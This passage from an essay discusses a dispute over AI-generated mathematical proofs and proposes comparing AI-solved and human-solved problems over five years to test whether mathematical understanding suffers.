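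Part of the dispute is about facts that mathematicians could investigate. They could take a set of problems solved by AI and a similar set solved by people, then check after five years whether anyone had found shorter proofs, used the methods elsewhere, or taught the ideas to students who could then explain them. If the AI proofs did as well as the human ones, the signatories would have less reason to fear that understanding will suffer. If they did worse, Nguyen could still say that the theorems were worth having, and Gowers that solving problems is a legitimate goal. As with the social problems that Rittel and Webber called wicked, the comparison would not show how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it.
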